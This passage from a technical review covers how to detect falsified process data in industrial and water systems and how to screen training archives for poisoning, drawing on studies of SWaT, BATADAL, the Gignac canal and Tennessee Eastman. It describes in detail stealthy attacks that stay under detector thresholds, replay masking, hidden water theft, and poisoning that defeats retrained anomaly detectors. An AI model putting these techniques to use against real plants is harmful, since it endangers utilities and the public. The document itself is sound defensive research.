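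The largest error that can escape detection shrinks as the falsification gets longer. An attacker who wants to go undetected for n samples can hold a reading at most threshold/n + b away from its prediction. At about ten samples an hour, the rate the published delays imply, the pressure reading could be wrong by up to 54 kPa (2%) for 20 hours, but by only 4.2 kPa for a year. This maximum can't fall below b, because the formula adds up absolute errors. Averaging the signed errors first would lower that limit, as it would for the squared statistics.

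### False readings that shut the plant down

The full Tennessee Eastman simulation has five main units and 41 noisy measurements. Krotofil and Cárdenas (2013), in *Resilience of Process Control Systems to Cyber-Physical Attacks*, used it to study how false readings affect the plant. Each of their 32 attacks held one of 16 sensor readings at the lowest or highest value it reached during a difficult feed disturbance. Of these attacks, 24 shut the plant down, after 0.3 to 8 hours.

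An attack of this kind leaves a short false record that ends in a shutdown, which engineers are unlikely to choose as an example of normal operation. The other eight attacks, including both on the purge rate reading, only raised costs or made the plant less steady, so they could continue for much longer. Editing the archive has no physical effect, so the plant's reaction doesn't limit how long false records made this way can run.

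### Sensors that normally move together

Mass balances don't contain pressures, but pressures in connected vessels tend to rise and fall together. *The Process Matters* (Krotofil, Larsen and Gollmann, 2015) proposed using such relationships to detect a sensor that reports realistic but false values. Krotofil's thesis describes tests of the idea on the full Tennessee Eastman simulation.

The method first sorts the 41 measurements into roughly 10 to 13 clusters of correlated sensors. It then calculates the correlations within each cluster over successive time windows and uses entropy to measure how much they vary. Entropy is zero when all the values in a set are the same and rises as they become more mixed. If one sensor's readings are false, they stop following the others, and the cluster's entropy increases.

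In one test, the attacker opened the purge valve and replaced the reactor pressure reading with a normal-looking signal. The reading's own entropy stayed normal, but the entropy of its cluster, which included two other pressures with correlations of about 0.95, rose. With 45-minute windows, the method failed on a cluster with weaker correlations of about 0.85. With a 12-hour sliding window, it detected the false signal there too, but with a delay.

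The method worked even when the attacker falsified every sensor in a cluster separately, because the false signals didn't move together. It failed when the attacker used one false signal for all three pressures, which is the statistical counterpart of a consistent falsification. Krotofil therefore recommends clusters that mix different types of signal from distant parts of the plant, and suggests using chemical analysers as known good signals if the plant can secure them.

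Normal operation can also break a correlation. One feed-rate sensor moved with its cluster during one disturbance but not during another, so Krotofil removed it. At steady state, the signals were so flat that the method had to average 850 samples, or 8.5 hours of data, to reveal the correlations. The thesis presents these results as individual examples and gives no detection or false alarm rates.

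There is less reason to expect this method to work on archived data. Krotofil assumes that the attacker works in real time on a sensor's small processor and can't know what the other signals will do next. Someone editing last month's data can see all the signals and use an ordinary computer. The clusters are also formed from plant data, so if the same person falsified the data from that period, the false relationships may look normal.

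### Limits on what genuine readings can be

In *A reachable set-based scheme for the detection of false data injection cyberattacks*, Narasimhan, El-Farra and Ellis (2023) describe a detector that calculates the reachable set, meaning every value that genuine readings could take at each time step, given limits on the noise, the disturbances and the starting state. The detector raises an alarm for any reading outside this set.

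One example has a single state that follows x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + d, where the disturbance d is between −1 and 1. If x starts at 0, it must be within ±1 after one step and ±1.9 after two, and it can never leave the range ±10. If an attacker multiplies every reading by 1.1, a true value of 10 becomes an impossible 11, but a true value of 5 becomes 5.5, which is still within the range. Once the limits have widened to nearly ±10, the detector catches the attack only when the true value is beyond about 9.1 in either direction.

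Narasimhan and colleagues tested the detector on a simulated chemical reactor and on another process with one state. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

| Process | Falsification | Runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Temperature's departure from normal understated by 15% | 854 |
| Reactor | The same, plus biases in both readings and a weakened control signal | 1,000 |
| One state, starting 10 units from its target | Readings 10% too high, control signal 10% too weak | 474 |
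| One state, starting 50 units from its target | The same | 1,000 |
| One state, starting 50 units away, different controller settings | The same | 638 |

The second reactor attack was easy to detect because its bias in the concentration reading was 10 to 20 times the largest possible noise. The first was more subtle, and its detection delay ranged from 0.01 to 4.59 hours in five-hour runs.

In the one-state process, a reading that exaggerates every departure from the target by 10% is almost correct when the process is close to its target and clearly wrong when it is far away. The segments most useful for training a model of the plant's dynamics may therefore also be where this type of falsification is easiest to find. In contrast, Narasimhan and colleagues tested biases that didn't scale with the process by adding random values between 0 and 1 to the readings and the control signal, where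 the noise limit was also 1. The detector caught the attack in every run, but sometimes only after 1,402 steps.

The detector raised no false alarms in the attack-free runs because it is designed to raise none while noise and disturbances stay within the assumed limits, as they did in the simulations. Real instruments produce occasional spikes, and limits wide enough to include them would also let more false readings through. Because the detector checks each step separately, a small bias that always stays inside the reachable set will never trigger it, however long the bias lasts.

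### From a live detector to an archive

All these detectors must raise an alarm before the plant is harmed. Reibelt and colleagues note that this limits the length of D4R's window, although longer windows cancel more noise. A screen that runs before training has no such deadline. It can use windows of weeks or months, repeat the calculation with a better model, and wait for laboratory results. Meter calibration and model accuracy then limit what it can detect.

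The screen can also use readings taken after the one being checked. In the tank, the flows and earlier levels predict the level at that moment, and working backwards from later levels gives a second estimate. Using both estimates reduces the smallest detectable error in a single level reading by 28%.

Later readings make a falsification even easier to detect when it ends. If the true readings resume in the hour after the four-day edit, the stored level appears to drop by 29 tonnes while the flow meters show nothing unusual, a mismatch of 39 standard deviations. A falsifier could avoid this by lowering the stored level as slowly as it was raised. The total mismatch over the eight days would then be zero, so the screen should test windows of several lengths, with a higher alarm limit to allow for the extra tests.

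Dynamic checks need data sampled often enough to show how the plant responded. The full Tennessee Eastman simulation records 100 samples an hour. If a plant's historian keeps only hourly averages, the data may be good enough for mass balances but will lack most of the detail that dynamic checks use.

Screens of archived data also can't use detection methods that intervene in the running plant. *Active multiplicative cyberattack detection utilizing controller switching for process systems* (Narasimhan, El-Farra and Ellis, 2022) describes a detector that occasionally switches the controller to settings under which the genuine process is stable but an attacked one is not. If there is an attack, the readings then move out of their normal range. Other researchers add a small secret signal to the controller's commands and check that the sensors respond to it. A plant could start adding such a signal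 now and keep a secret record of it outside the historian, so that a future screen could check whether the archived readings contain the right response.

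## Trials on water testbeds, network models and a canal

Water systems suit balance checks because nothing reacts and total mass is the only quantity to account for. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *Breaking the Flow and the Bank*, write the tank balance in terms of the level h as

h(k+1) = h(k) + (Δt/A)(inflow − outflow),

where Δt is the length of the time step and A the tank's cross-sectional area. If A is 2 m² and the inflow exceeds the outflow by 0.5 m³ an hour, the level must rise by 0.25 m in an hour.

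Researchers also have water-system data with labelled attacks, so they can count how many attacks a detector catches and misses. Most of the data comes from testbeds and simulations, since few details of real attacks on utilities are public.

### Tank checks on the SWaT testbed

Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a six-stage treatment testbed in Singapore. Its first tank, T101, has a flow meter on the inlet and a level gauge, and a pump sends water to a later tank, T301. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes an attack that freezes T101's level reading. The controller opens the inlet valve only when the reading falls to a low mark, so the valve stays shut while the pump empties the tank, which could damage the pump. The falsified record shows water leaving, none entering and a constant level. A tank balance would expose the attack if the outflow can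 be taken from another meter or from the pump's normal rate.

Adepu and Mathur (2016), in *Using Process Invariants to Detect Cyber Attacks on a Water Treatment System*, programmed a check of this kind into one SWaT controller. They derived one invariant, a relationship that holds whenever the process works normally, from a single part of the plant. They then launched three types of stealthy attack in different plant states, aiming to overflow a tank or reduce production, and also studied the effect of a power failure. Even with one invariant, they found practical difficulties that an operating plant would have to solve.

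Meter errors are one likely difficulty. Junejo and Yau report in *Data Driven Physical Modelling for Intrusion Detection* that SWaT's sensors sometimes show a flow when the valve is closed. A balance would count that as water that entered the tank and disappeared. But engineers can measure the error when the valve is closed, because the true flow is then zero.

In *Multistage Downstream Attack Detection in a Cyber Physical System*, Qadeer, Murguia and colleagues ran balances for T101 and T301 together on the real testbed. They estimated both levels with a filter closely related to the Kalman filter. They used a bad-data test, which raises an alarm if a single prediction error exceeds about 0.46 mm, and a CUSUM test. They falsified only T101's level.

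| Change to T101's level reading | Tests at T101 | Tests at T301 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset of 10 mm | Both detect it | Both detect it |
| Chosen to pass the bad-data test | Only CUSUM detects it | Both detect it |
| Chosen to pass both tests | Neither detects it | Detected |

Qadeer and colleagues conclude that an attacker can hide at one stage but that the effects appear at the next. Their equations suggest a different explanation for the alarms at T301. T301's level and flow readings were genuine, so its balance still closed, but the estimator also adds 15% of T101's prediction error to its estimate of T301's level, which can trigger the alarms.

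That makes the evidence at T301 weak. With the published settings, an attack that just passes T101's bad-data test shifts T301's average error by less than a quarter of its limit. This would raise T301's alarm rate from about 4% of readings without an attack to about 6%. In the test with the 10 mm offset, T101's detector responded at once and T301's responded 17 seconds later. If the detector checks one reading a second, a 4% false alarm rate gives an even chance of at least one alarm in 17 seconds even without an attack.

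T101's own record contains much stronger evidence. To pass both tests there, the false reading has to stay about 0.33 mm from each prediction, but the predictions follow the false readings, as in the Kalman filter example. At one reading a second, the stored level could drift about 0.45 m an hour from the level the flow meters imply, in a tank that held about 0.5 m of water. An hourly balance on T101 alone would expose that drift.

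These results also depend on which attacks the researchers chose. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems* warns that researchers can always create attacks that their detector catches. It recommends judging a detector by the trade-off between the harm an undetected attack can do and the time between false alarms.

*InvarLLM* (2024) automates the search for invariants, using a large language model to help extract them and then checking them against plant data. It reports 29 true positives on SWaT and 13 on WADI, a water distribution testbed, with no false positives, but these counts don't show what share of attacks it missed. The method looks for a jump in regression error when a time window contains both normal and attack data. A falsification that fills the whole window may not cause this jump, so in an archive the method is best suited to finding where false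 data start and end.

### The BATADAL competition

*The Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes BATADAL, a competition in which seven teams looked for attacks on a simulated town water network. The network, C-Town, is based on a real one and has 388 junctions, 429 pipes, seven tanks and 11 pumps. Nine controllers send readings to the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system that operators use to monitor and run the network. The teams received hourly values of 43 variables, including tank levels, flows, pressures and whether each pump was on.

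One training set covered a year without attacks. Another contained seven attacks, most of them partly labelled or unlabelled. The teams had to find seven new attacks, lasting 407 hours in total, in a test set of 2,089 hours.

The ranking score gave equal weight to detection speed and to accuracy in classifying each hour. An algorithm that raised an alarm every hour would have scored 0.75, so the last two columns are a better guide to how useful each method would be for screening an archive.

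| Method | Score | Attacks found | Attack hours flagged (of 407) | Clean hours flagged (of 1,682) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic simulation and classifier | 0.970 | 7 | 388 | 5 |
| Outlier tests, neural network and PCA | 0.949 | 7 | 375 | 69 |
| PCA | 0.927 | 7 | 341 | 5 |
| Recurrent neural networks | 0.894 | 6 | 362 | 45 |
| Physical rules, then neural network | 0.802 | 7 | 349 | 541 |
| Control rules, patterns and hydraulic relationships | 0.773 | 7 | 134 | 14 |
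| Random forest trained on labelled attacks | 0.534 | 3 | 161 | 195 |

Mashor Housh and Ziv Ohar built the winning hydraulic simulation. At its false alarm rate, a year of clean data would produce about 26 hours of false alarms, compared with about 360 for the runner-up. PCA raised equally few false alarms without a hydraulic model, but it flagged only 84% of the attack hours, while the simulation flagged 95%. Physical knowledge did not guarantee a good result, since two other entries that used hydraulic relationships came fifth and sixth.

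Unlike the SWaT tanks, a distribution network delivers water through thousands of taps, and the organisers did not tell the teams how much customers used. Housh and Ohar, who won, therefore estimated the demand at every junction from the readings, simulated the network with those demands in the program EPANET, and classified the differences between the simulated and recorded values.

Estimating demand uses up redundancy that could otherwise help expose false readings. If the readings show more water entering a district while its tank level stays the same, customers may have used more water, or a reading may be false. In C-Town, however, demand followed a regular pattern, so an unusual estimate was suspicious. Housh and Ohar (2018), in *Model-based approach for cyber-physical attack detection in water distribution systems*, note that hydraulic rules alone can't fully identify complex attacks,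 so they add anomaly detection. The combined method achieved the best known performance on the BATADAL data.

Taormina and colleagues caution that the teams had the network model that generated the data. A real utility would face less regular demand, uncertain pipe roughness and pump performance, and noisy sensors. Seven simulated attacks are also a small sample.

### Attacks masked in the record

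In four of the seven test attacks, the simulated attacker also changed the data sent to the SCADA system to hide the attack. In two of them, a false low level reading kept a valve open until tank T2 overflowed, but the two differed in how much of the record was false.

In attack 9, which lasted 65 hours, the attacker disguised only the rise in T2's level, so the valve's flow reading still showed the extra water. In attack 12, which lasted 100 hours, the attacker replaced T2's level, the valve's flow and status, and the pressures on both sides of the valve with values recorded at the same hour one or two days earlier, so the copied level and inflow agreed.

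The winning entry detected both attacks immediately. In attack 12, the extra water came from elsewhere in the network, where the readings remained genuine. A balance around T2 alone could therefore close even though the network as a whole did not fit the model. The entry also immediately detected the other two masked attacks, which again replayed only some of the network's readings. It was late only for the last attack, which had no masking, and its speed score implies a delay of about seven hours.

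*Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) notes that T2 returns to its normal cycle immediately after attack 12, although an overflowing tank should need time to use up the excess water. In a real network, the tank would probably still be full when the replay stopped, and its recorded level would jump. The simulation may have omitted this clue.

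### Hidden withdrawals from the Gignac canal

The Canal de Gignac in southern France is a working irrigation canal that researchers use for experiments. Gates divide such a canal into pools, and farmers take water from them through offtakes. Two groups of studies there tested data reconciliation on real records and showed how false readings could hide water theft.

In *Static and Dynamic Data Reconciliation for an Irrigation Canal*, Bedjaoui, Litrico and colleagues (2008) looked for faulty sensors, faulty gates and unmeasured withdrawals. The gate they studied has no direct flow meter, so they calculated the flow in three ways: from the gate opening and the water levels on either side, from the downstream level alone, and from a velocity sensor combined with a level. These four readings gave three estimates of the flow, which allow two independent comparisons.

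The comparisons at the gate can detect a bad sensor but not a withdrawal further up the pool, because all three estimates describe only the water that reaches the gate. A dynamic model of the whole pool can detect both but can't tell them apart. Using both methods makes it possible to distinguish them, since a withdrawal is the likely cause if the pool doesn't balance but the gate readings agree. The gate comparisons also showed that the curve used to convert level into flow had drifted.

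Amin, Litrico and colleagues (2010), in *Stealthy deception attacks on water SCADA systems*, showed that an attacker could withdraw water and hide the loss with false data. They tested the attack in a simulation of shallow water flow, then on the Gignac canal, where they took water undetected until the attack ended. The first part of *Cyber Security of Water SCADA Systems* also reports a field test at Gignac. It assumes the attacker knows the canal's dynamics, the settings of the diagnostic system and the signals between sensors and controllers.

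One false level reading can be enough to hide an unmetered withdrawal. Suppose someone withdraws 50 m³ an hour from a pool with a surface area of 5,000 m². The true level falls by 10 mm an hour. If the false reading adds that drop back, the record shows a steady level with equal inflow and outflow. In the earlier tank examples, changing the level alone would have upset the balance, but here the false level offsets the unmetered withdrawal.

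A well-instrumented gate could still expose the false level. Suppose the true difference in level across the gate is 0.30 m, but after ten hours the record shows 0.40 m. Flow through the gate varies with the square root of that difference, so the gate equation would overstate the flow by about 15%, while the velocity sensor and the downstream level would still give the correct flow. The comparisons that Bedjaoui and colleagues designed for faulty sensors would also help detect this kind of theft, unless the attacker altered a second reading, such as the gate position.

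In the second part of the same work, Amin, Litrico and colleagues (2013) propose detecting attacks with a bank of observers, which are estimators that are each unaffected by one type of fault or attack. The pattern of alarms helps to identify the cause. Amin's thesis, *On Cyber Security for Networked Control Systems*, tested an observer-based method on several attack scenarios. The field test demonstrated the attack and exposed weaknesses in the canal's SCADA system, but it did not show that the detection method works in the field.

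In *Time Evolution Pattern Analysis for Cyber Attack Detection in a Two-tank Benchmark*, Quevedo, Sánchez and colleagues found a similar problem in a two-tank system, where false level readings hide the theft of water. The attacks were hard to detect by comparing the readings with a model's predictions, but analysing how each sensor's readings changed over time exposed some of them.

### Which attacks left a balance open

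Detecting these attacks with a balance depended less on the size of the false reading than on having a separate genuine measurement of the same water.

| Attack | Readings altered | Local balance | Remaining evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, frozen level | One level | Open whenever the true level changes | Flow readings |
| SWaT, constant offset | One level | Open only at the start and end | A jump in level |
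| SWaT, drift that passes both tests | One level | Open by a small amount each second | Balance over an hour |
| BATADAL attack 9 | One level | Open, but extra demand could explain it | Usual demand pattern |
| BATADAL attack 12 | Level, valve flow and status, two pressures | Closed or nearly closed | Readings elsewhere in the network |
| Gignac-style theft | One level, with an unmetered withdrawal | Closed | Other readings at the gate |

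None of these attacks falsified readings across a whole network in a way that satisfied every equation. Albustami and Taha note that the BATADAL attacks were not designed to be stealthy. In a 2025 study, they simulated attacks on two standard network models, Net1 and Net3, using the physical equations along with chi-squared and CUSUM tests. An attack designed only to pass the statistical tests could still violate the mass or energy balance. Attacks that also satisfied the physical equations could raise pumping costs and change water flows for long periods without being detected.

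The attacker in Albustami and Taha's study needs to know only the targeted sensors and the pipes and pumps connected to them. That seems to conflict with BATADAL, where distant readings could reveal a local change. The difference may be that Albustami and Taha let the attacker alter demand readings too. A false demand reading at the next junction can then account for a false flow in one pipe, so the false flow doesn't have to match readings across the network. If a billing department read customer meters and stored the readings separately, the attacker couldn't do this at junctions where those meters cover all the demand.

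## Experiments that poison a model's training data

A screen has to catch enough falsified data to protect the model that trains on the rest. Researchers find out how much is enough by corrupting a known share of a training set, training a model on it, and measuring how much worse the model performs. In some experiments, less than an hour of bad readings was enough to ruin a detector, while others needed several times more false data than the original training set contained.

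### Attack records in the normal data

Ozbek and colleagues trained eleven anomaly detectors on normal data from the SWaT water treatment testbed, then repeated the training with three kinds of contamination. Two added readings from attack periods as if they were normal. The researchers picked these readings either at random or for their closeness to the average normal reading. The third added random noise to some normal readings. Contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean training data.

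The table gives each detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | What it measures | F1, clean training data | Worst F1 with contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 successive readings | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Density of nearby training points | 0.88 | 0.22 |
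| Angle-based | Angles to nearby training points | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one reading | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the fifth-nearest training point | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around the data | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | Distance from the main directions of variation | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histogram | Rarity of each tag's value | 0.77 | 0.76 |
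| Cluster-based | Distance from clusters of training points | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | Ease of separating a point by random splits | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from a trimmed centre | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Adding randomly chosen attack readings equal to 1% of the training data cut the best detector's F1 from 0.88 to 0.44. For a detector that trains on all the normal data, 1% is about 2,800 readings, or 46 minutes of operation at one reading a second. The nearest-neighbour detector's F1 fell from 0.85 to about 0.34. Five similar attack readings in its training data are enough to make another look normal. PCA summarises the whole training set, so a small share of bad readings hardly changes it.

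The test design probably exaggerates the damage. Ozbek and colleagues split most of the data at random, so a detector could be trained on one second of an attack and tested on the next. The readings injected into the LSTM autoencoder's training data came from the same attack recording as its test data, and some may have been in both sets. If a plant's archive contains one kind of attack, a detector trained on it might lose much less of its ability to detect a different kind.

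The results still set a demanding target for a screen. The LSTM autoencoder did almost as badly with 1% contamination as in its worst case, so a screen that cut contamination from 10% to about 1% might barely help it. The ordinary autoencoder deteriorated more gradually, so removing most of the bad data should help it more. Ozbek and colleagues tested nothing below 1%, so their results don't show how low contamination must be to do no harm.

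Random noise had little effect on any detector, but its standard deviation was only 15% of each tag's normal variation. A balance screen would probably find this noise easily. If a tank's level has a standard deviation of 100 mm, the noise adds jumps of about 15 mm from one second to the next, far more than the metered flows could cause. Attack records do more harm, but those with correct readings would pass the same screen.

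Ozbek and colleagues point out that a model that tolerates mild noise may not tolerate biased, persistent, coordinated or physically constrained changes. They tested none of these, so their benchmark can't show how much harm a consistent falsification would do.

### False readings that must pass the current detector

A plant that regularly retrains its detector can leave out any data that triggers an alarm. A falsifier then has to change the readings slowly enough for the current detector to accept each step. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found that an autoencoder trained this way on SWaT data resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks, but later experiments overturned that result.

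In 2021, Kravchik and colleagues tried two ways of generating poisoned training data for seven SWaT attacks. Each attack uses a false level reading to make the controller overflow or drain a tank. The poisoned data contained earlier false readings from the same gauge, so that an autoencoder retrained on them would accept the attack as normal. The simpler method succeeded in 25 of 28 combinations of attack and detector setting. It needed 1 to 39 false sequences, each long enough to follow the signal's normal cycle.

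The researchers assumed an attacker who knows everything about the detector, and they altered recorded data instead of running the testbed. On artificial signals, the poison was often several times larger than the original training set. Ozbek and colleagues needed far less because they added attack readings directly to the training data without a detector screening them.

In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022), Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues extended the work to the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, where the controllers react to every false reading. They devised four attacks that each falsify one sensor and shut the plant down.

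| Falsified reading | Alarms without poisoning | Alarms after poisoning | False sequences used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed of one reactant, too high | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| Separator outflow, too high | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| Separator outflow, too low | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| Separator outflow, fixed value | 133 | 0 | 4 |

The 71 remaining alarms came just before the shutdown, too late to be useful. Poisoning was harder than it was with recorded data, because the false readings could shut the plant down early and the controllers' reactions could trigger alarms on other sensors.

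Both papers report the same three defences. The first is a lower alarm threshold. The main experiments used a very permissive threshold of 0.2, or 20% of each signal's normal range. In a tank whose level normally varies over 300 mm, the detector would accept errors of up to 60 mm. At 0.1, many poisoning attempts failed, and on SWaT the threshold could be lowered to 0.05 without causing false alarms.

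The second defence makes the detector examine longer sequences of readings. This usually forced the attacker to use more poisoned data, and it lowered the F1 score on SWaT only from 0.85 to between 0.82 and 0.83. The third defence runs two detectors side by side, one for short sequences and one for long ones. In one test on artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 false sequences to defeat the first detector and 5 to defeat the second, but 62 to defeat both together.

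Using a detector that the attacker doesn't know about may also help. In the 2022 experiments, poison designed for an autoencoder failed against a convolutional network, a different type of neural network, in all 70 combinations tested. The poison reduced that network's error during the attack, but not by enough to hide the attack.

Neither paper tested a mass balance, although the SWaT attacks seem well suited to one because they falsify a level and leave the flow readings genuine. A balance also has an advantage over any detector that learns from recent data, because its coefficients don't change when the plant retrains its models. If someone lowers the tank's outflow reading by another 0.5 tonnes an hour each month, a detector retrained monthly has to catch a shift of only 0.5 tonnes an hour each time, which is less than the noise in a single hour's imbalance. After ten months the balance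 is out by 5 tonnes an hour, about seven standard deviations. The plant would lose this advantage if it reset the meter's zero each month to make the balance close.

### Poisoned data and linear models

Many data-driven controllers rely on a linear model of how the plant responds to its inputs. Engineers fit it by least squares, choosing the coefficients that minimise the squared prediction errors. Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, studied whether standard tests of those errors, called residuals, can reveal that someone altered the data before the fit. The true system follows the same equation as in D4R, with random noise v added:

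x(k+1) = A_d x(k) + B_d u(k) + v(k).

The engineer has one recording of every state and input, with enough variation to determine all the coefficients. If someone changes the recorded states by Δx and the inputs by Δu, the noise appears to grow by

Δx(k+1) − A_d Δx(k) − B_d Δu(k).

Russo shows that the error in the fitted coefficients comes from the real noise plus an extra term, and that this error grows when the recorded data vary less. The extra term is the amount by which the false changes violate the plant's equations, so a dynamic balance with the correct coefficients would measure it directly. If the term is zero, the true coefficients fit the false data as well as they fitted the genuine data. A falsification that satisfies every equation in such a model therefore can't easily make the model learn the wrong equations, although it can still cause errors in a model that predicts something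 else.

An engineer who is fitting A_d and B_d doesn't know their true values, and can only examine the residuals of the fitted model. Russo considers three tests:

- **Size.** If the false changes are independent of the noise, they make the residuals larger on average. The test requires some knowledge of the normal noise level.
- **Correlation over time.** A false state enters two successive equations, so it can make neighbouring residuals correlated.
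- **Usefulness of the input.** If the recorded input no longer helps to predict the state, the input record may be false.

One of Russo's examples shows why the last test is needed. The input's true effect is 0.5, but random values with the same distribution replace the recorded input. The false input looks normal by itself, but the fitted effect shrinks towards zero as more data are added. The test statistic for the input's usefulness was 233 on 1,000 clean samples and 0.15 on 1,000 poisoned ones. In a plant, this would look like a valve whose recorded movements have no effect on the flow.

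The size test easily caught a crude attack on a system with four states and 200 samples, even when the changes were small compared with the data. Russo then designed an attack that kept all the test statistics close to their original values. With 500 samples and a limit of 5% on each relative change, the average error was about 2 in A_d and 0.15 in B_d. An error of 2 means that for some states the model's next prediction is wrong by twice the size of the state. The residual tests detected no anomaly. Russo suggests encrypting the data or adding a watermark, a hidden signal that would reveal tampering.

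Residual tests can miss such changes because the fitted coefficients adapt to the false data. Suppose someone raises all the tank's inflow readings by 10%, and an engineer fits

change in contents = b × inflow − c × outflow.

The correct value of b is 1, but the fit gives 0.91. The residuals look normal because the smaller coefficient compensates for the larger readings. A mass balance fixes b at 1, so at an inflow of 50 tonnes an hour it shows an imbalance of about 5 tonnes an hour. The balance protects only the coefficients that conservation laws fix in advance. A valve's response or a heat transfer coefficient has to be estimated from data, and someone who falsifies those data may leave every balance closed.

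The harm also depends on how much the plant varied during the training period. Suppose a plant's energy use is proportional to its throughput, which averages 50 tonnes an hour with a standard deviation of 2. Someone raises all the flow readings by 5% in a random tenth of the records, so the mass balances still close. In a strictly proportional model, the fitted coefficient is only 0.5% too low. If the model also has a constant term, the slope is estimated from the small variations in throughput and comes out 13% too low. Because the same falsification can cause such different errors, a limit on the share of false data can't guarantee that a model is safe.

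### Judging a filter by the model it protects

Finding bad records is useful only if removing them improves the model. *Text-Informed Training Data Filtering for Enhanced Virtual Flow Meter Performance* (Nesland, Grimstad and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared filters by the accuracy of the model trained on the filtered data. The model was a soft sensor that estimates an oil well's liquid flow from its pressures.

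The data came from a simulator. Ten wells supplied 311 training records and 500 clean records for testing. In each well, 30% to 60% of the training records were faulty. The researchers gave a large language model the sensor readings, operators' comments and examples from three other wells, and asked it which records to exclude.

| Filter | Average error in predicted flow |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
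| Statistical outlier test (Mahalanobis distance) | 9.4% |
| Language model, comments only | 8.0% |
| Language model, readings only | 7.1% |
| Language model, readings and comments | 5.4% |
| Perfect filter | 4.1% |

Filtering on the readings alone achieved 64% of the improvement that a perfect filter would bring, and adding the comments raised this to 85%. The two sources helped identify different problems, as the filters that used only one of them agreed on just 74% of records.

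Comments helped partly because many of the faulty records were internally consistent. For most types of fault, the researchers changed the simulated well itself, for example by narrowing the pipe to represent mineral deposits. The simulator then calculated pressures and flows that agreed with one another, as they would in a real well with that problem. These readings may look unusual beside the well's other records, but they contain no contradiction that a balance could detect. A comment about dissolving a hydrate plug (an ice-like blockage) is separate evidence that the well was not in its normal state.

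None of these records were deliberately falsified, and comments would help less against falsification because operators don't write about changes they haven't noticed. A comment could still expose a falsified segment indirectly, for instance if the log lists a pump as out for repair while the archive shows it running. The benchmark also favored the use of comments, since operators described the fault in 55% of the faulty records and no normal record had a comment that suggested a fault. If the falsifier could also edit the log, a reassuring note might lead the language model to keep a bad record.

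Another option is to correct suspect readings instead of removing them. Zong, Jia and He (2026), in *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference*, use a language model to read a plant's documents and describe what each tag measures and where its value comes from. A numerical program then uses these descriptions to choose other tags as references for each reading. Zong and colleagues warn that correlation alone doesn't make a tag a safe reference, since two tags may share an instrument or a formula. When a reading conflicts with reliable references, the program moves it towards the value they imply. The correction reduced the average prediction error by 30.7% in tests on real data and by 80.3% when the researchers deliberately corrupted the inputs.

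The method needs clean data to learn the normal relationships, which a poisoned archive may not provide. It also treats a disagreement that affects many tags at once as a real change in operation and withholds its corrections. This is sensible for independent faults, but it could leave a coordinated falsification uncorrected.

### The missing test of a balance filter

No published study appears to have used balance reconciliation to filter deliberately poisoned training data and then evaluated the model trained on what remained. *BALLAST* (2026) comes closest, describing a defence for a digital twin (a model that learns to predict a plant's readings) and testing it against poisoning of 10% of the data. A separate monitor compares the change in a tank's volume with the flow expected from the valve and pump commands.

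If the twin agrees with the sensors but the balance fails, the monitor classifies the sensor data as false and the twin as trained on them. This can reveal a poisoned twin, but it doesn't show whether screening the data before training would have protected it. *BALLAST* also says that the defence doesn't cover an attacker who changes the readings and command logs together so that the balance closes. Such an attack could even mislead the monitor, which identifies the twin as the source of the error when the twin disagrees with the sensors and the balance closes. A twin trained on clean data would also disagree with readings falsified in this way.

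The missing experiment could start with a simulated plant, where the researchers know every true value. They would add realistic meter noise and calibration errors, falsify part of the archive, apply a filter and train a model on the remaining segments. The main result would be the model's error on clean data from a later period. The researchers would need to run several filters on the same archives.

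| Filter | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| None | Harm done by the falsification |
| Random deletion of as much data as the balance screen removes | Cost of having less training data |
| Usual deletion of outliers | Protection from existing practice |
| Balance screen | Protection from the balances |
| Balance screen with one trusted meter | Value of a reading the falsifier can't alter |
| Deletion of exactly the falsified segments | Best result a filter could achieve |

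Random deletion matters because losing genuine data could make the model worse even if the screen found every false reading. Another run, on an archive with no falsified data, would measure this harm in ordinary use. The researchers should also train on reconciled values to see how much smearing offsets the benefit of lower noise.

The falsifications should include a bias on one meter, a coordinated change that stays just below the alarm limit, a consistent falsification and a copied segment. Each should cover between 0.1% and 10% of the archive, since the SWaT benchmark leaves the range below 1% untested. The archive should also contain ordinary meter faults, because a real screen would have to deal with both. According to the algebra, the balance screen will do no better than random deletion against a consistent falsification unless it has a trusted meter. If it does better without one,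 it must have detected some other feature of the false data.

The experiments should test at least three kinds of model: a soft sensor, an anomaly detector and a dynamic model for control. This is because the same false readings can be almost harmless to one model and serious for another, as the energy example shows. Some experiments should also include false readings in the data used to set the screen's limits. Ozbek and colleagues kept their calibration data free of added contamination, but a plant with a falsified archive can't guarantee that.

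About 200 simulated archives for each combination would be enough to distinguish 90% detection power from 80%. The researchers should fix the false alarm rate in advance, then repeat the test with a falsifier who knows the balances, the noise levels and the alarm limits. A second test could use the real instruments on several of SWaT's tanks and treat one flow meter's separate record as trusted.

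## Nuclear and electricity accounts checked for deliberate falsification

Nobody has run that experiment yet, but inspectors and utilities have long used balances to check records that people may have reason to falsify. Nuclear inspectors look for signs that a plant's operator has removed plutonium or uranium and falsified the accounts to hide it. Electricity companies look for customers whose meters record less electricity than they use. In both fields, the records can be false even when the balance closes.

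### Material unaccounted for

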